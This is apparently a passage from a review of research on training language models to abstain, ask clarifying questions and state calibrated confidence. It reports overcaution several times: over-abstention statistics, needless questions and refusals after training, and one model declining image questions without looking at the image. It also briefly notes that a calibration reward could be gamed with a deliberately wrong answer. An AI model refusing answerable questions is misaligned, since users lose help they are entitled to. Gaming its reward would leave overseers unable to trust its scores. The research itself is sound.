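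*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested a simpler instruction on 744 questions, some from *AbstentionBench*. The model was told to answer if the given information was enough to do so, and otherwise to abstain. Qwen3-4B's success rate on unanswerable questions rose from 47.0% to 74.8%.

The researchers then trained the model to behave as if it always had this instruction. They used a single maths problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the initial rate is missing. The model wrote 32 replies without the instruction, and the researchers adjusted it to bring its probabilities for each token closer to those of an unchanged copy that had the instruction. They repeated this ten times. The success rate on unanswerable questions reached 86.1%. When they trained on the same problem with the initial rate included, the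 success rate stayed at 45.8%, so the gain depended on the missing fact.

A reply counted as a success only if the model finished its reasoning. Before training, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of over 4,500 tokens on unanswerable questions, so some of its failures may have been unfinished replies rather than confident wrong answers. In the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, training did worse than the instruction (64.1% against 69.6%).

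### Some newer models abstain a great deal

More reasoning still reduces abstention in some newer models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested this on instructions for robots, such as a request involving an object that isn't in the picture. Across the GPT-5.4 family, higher reasoning effort made the models abstain less often, while model size had little effect.

Other recent models abstain often even at high reasoning effort. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research. Each question appeared once with the right answer among the options and once with another wrong option in its place. The models could always choose "I abstain from answering". The last column below is estimated from the published scores.

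| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer removed | Accuracy when it answered, right answer listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | about 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 58% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across the eight models, and the increase was statistically reliable only for Astra and Fable. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right answer is listed, but abstaining is still reasonable if a model can't identify that answer. With the right answer listed, Astra gave about 34 right and 3 wrong answers per 100 questions, while Sol gave about 58 right and 42 wrong. By abstaining more often, Astra lost some correct answers but avoided nearly all the errors.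 No expert checked the questions, so some of the official answers may be wrong.

A test on satellite images gives clearer evidence of excessive caution. In *EarthRecord* (2026), GPT-6 Astra declined 58.5% of its attempts at questions that required a map, and was right in 98.0% of the attempts it answered. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined 8.9% and was right in 75.9% of those it answered. However, across a wider set of questions about recognising what an image shows, Astra declined 25 questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. Astra had usually declined without looking at an image.

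### Choosing the right question

Abstaining protects the user from a wrong answer, but a good clarifying question can lead to a right one. The model has to work out which fact to ask for. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that each lack exactly one necessary fact. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the task is to find how many she has now. The model chooses from a list of questions, and the right one is how many eggs she had at first.

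The best models chose the right question to ask for more than 90% of school maths problems, but for no more than 50% of logic puzzles and 48% of planning problems. The researchers also gave the models complete versions of the puzzles to test whether the puzzles themselves were too hard. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one complete version of every logic puzzle, but chose the right question for only 37% of the incomplete ones. This suggests that finding the missing fact is a separate skill from using it. However, the complete puzzles had true-or-false answers, so a model could solve one by guessing, which weakens this evidence. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

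### Rewarding useful questions

An early method for teaching this skill rewards questions whose replies help the model give a better answer. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, used everyday requests, such as advice on preparing for a job interview, and descriptions of invented users. The training works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a request and a description of the user, and writes an ideal answer for that person.
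2. The model in training, Mistral 7B, receives only the request. It asks up to three questions, and another model answers them in the role of the user. The two models hold ten such conversations for each combination of request and user.
3. The researchers add each conversation to the original model's prompt and compute the probability of the ideal answer. They keep the conversation that makes the ideal answer most likely.
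4. They train the model on the questions in that conversation and on a final answer that the model wrote itself. Then they repeat the process with the improved model asking the questions.

After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of requests. The figure fell to 65% when a different model played the user, and reached at most 62% with a third model. Without the final answers in step 4, the model learned to keep asking questions and lost the ability to answer. Training on GPT-4's ideal answers also failed, because those answers used details the user had never mentioned, and the model learned to invent such details.

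Every training conversation in *STaR-GATE* included at least one question, so the method taught the model what to ask but not when. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward the two separately. The reward for what to ask depends on how much the user's reply helps:

gain = log p(right answer, with the reply) − log p(right answer, without the reply)

A fixed copy of the model computes the probability of the right answer with and without the reply. If the reply raises it from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. A reply that only repeats the original question adds almost nothing. For deciding when to ask, the model gains 0.3 points if it asks about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 if it doesn't ask about one or if it asks about a clear question.

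In one test case, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. A model that had only been given a prompt asked for "more context", got no useful information from the reply and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure.

On 1,952 questions about financial reports, the trained 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous questions. Its answers scored 0.795 for overlap with the expected wording, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that had only imitated sample conversations never asked and scored 0.581. Without the reward for when to ask, the model asked about 17.1% of ambiguous questions. Removing the reward for what to ask had less effect on that rate, but lowered the quality of the answers the model gave after asking for clarification.

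In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) instead score a model's questions against a checklist of missing facts. The model earns 1 point for a question that covers the whole list and 0.8 for one that covers part of it. It loses 0.8 points for a question that covers none of it, and 2 points for answering before the final turn. On 400 incomplete questions, this training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of answers it gave after obtaining every missing fact rose from 21.4% to 67.9%.

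Asking better questions may not explain the whole gain in accuracy. The trained model also improved from 65.3% to 93.6% on complete medical exam questions, overtaking GPT-4.1, which is surprising for such a small model. This suggests that it had become much better at these exams even when it didn't need to ask anything.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer and say how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a reward based on the Brier score:

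reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer at 90% confidence scores 0 − 0.9² = −0.81. The same answer at 20% confidence scores 0 − 0.2² = −0.04.

| Answer | Reward at 90% confidence | Reward at 20% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Wrong | −0.81 | −0.04 |

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. The expected reward simplifies to

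p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, and stating 90% gives 0.27. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but get no reward.

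Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions with supporting paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. They compared the new reward with an ordinary one based only on correctness.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind of question | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
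| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, reducing its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. On the other datasets, the new reward halved the error compared with ordinary training, but the remaining error of 0.21 is still large.

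The reward doesn't train a model to abstain or to ask for a missing fact. A model that states the true probability p that its answer is correct has an expected reward of p², which is never below zero, so it gains nothing by abstaining. In the appeal example, a well-trained model might reply "30 days" with 20% confidence. The low confidence would be a useful warning, but the user would still have to work out that the answer depends on the country.

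### Needless questions and refusals

Training a model to ask or abstain more often usually also makes it do so when it shouldn't. The table compares models before and after training. For Li, Wu and Meng, "before" is the version trained only to imitate sample conversations.

| Study and behaviour | When needed, before | When needed, after | When not needed, before | When not needed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
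| Zhao and colleagues: asking | 64.7% | 94.1% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Li, Wu and Meng: asking | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 26.0% |
| Li and Gu, Qwen3-4B: abstaining | 47.0% | 86.1% | 0% | 3.2% |

The first row comes from a separate test, whose published percentages suggest it had only 17 vague tasks and eight clear ones. The 37.5% therefore probably represents three needless questions on the eight clear tasks. The over-asking is still unsurprising, because the training questions all had something missing and the reward penalised an immediate answer even if it was right.

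The 26.0% in the second row matters more than it seems to, because only 16% of the questions in that dataset are ambiguous. At these rates, for every 100 questions it received, the model would ask about 14 useful questions and 22 needless ones. A prompt can also cause needless questions. When Yadav and colleagues told a model to check its data against the question, it queried 21 of 53 clear cases.

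The third row looks much better, but Qwen3-4B also abstained needlessly on some questions, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. Some other training examples raised needless abstention further, to nearly 7%.

Models can be trained to ask questions without asking too many. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask about incomplete software tasks, rewarding questions that were useful and that the user could answer. The model matched GPT-5's results while asking 41% fewer questions.

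It is also unclear how well the training carries over to unfamiliar questions. Li, Wu and Meng's model asked for clarification on only 5.6% of questions from TriviaQA, which was not in its training data. Huang and colleagues estimated that about 16% of TriviaQA's questions are underspecified, so the model may have missed many of them, though Li, Wu and Meng take the low rate as a sign that it doesn't over-ask. Calibration training can also make a model less accurate on other subjects. Damani and colleagues tried a version for maths that first imitated sample analyses of uncertainty. On other subjects, it had the lowest calibration error, but its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training.

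### What people do with an answer, and with a hedge

Training a model to admit doubt is worthwhile only if people take notice. They may be less willing to admit their own ignorance once a machine has offered an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult an AI model, which the researchers chose because it nearly always got these questions wrong.

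In one experiment, people without AI advice declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people who could consult the model. Across the three experiments that recorded accuracy, people with no money at stake answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. In the experiment that also measured confidence, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. The advice led people to guess wrongly instead of saying "I don't know", and also to give up answers they would otherwise have got right.

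Paying 10 cents for a right answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one helped a little. In the fourth experiment, people with access to AI declined 8% of the questions when money was at stake and 2% when it wasn't. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically.

These figures don't show how much harm AI advice does in general, because the researchers selected questions on which the advice was wrong. GPT-5.5 and other leading models often answered those questions correctly. The experiments also didn't compare confident advice with hedged advice, so they can't separate the effect of confident wording from the effect of having an answer available.

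Steyvers and colleagues adjusted the wording of models' explanations to reflect how confident the model was in each answer. People's trust then matched the models' accuracy more closely, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This supports training models to express doubt, if the doubt is informative. The hedges that Sadi and colleagues studied were barely informative and would help much less.

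A hedge also has to make clear what the user should do next. "It's probably 30 days" may make a user less sure of the deadline, but "It's 30 days in some countries; where do you live?" shows them that they need to give their country.
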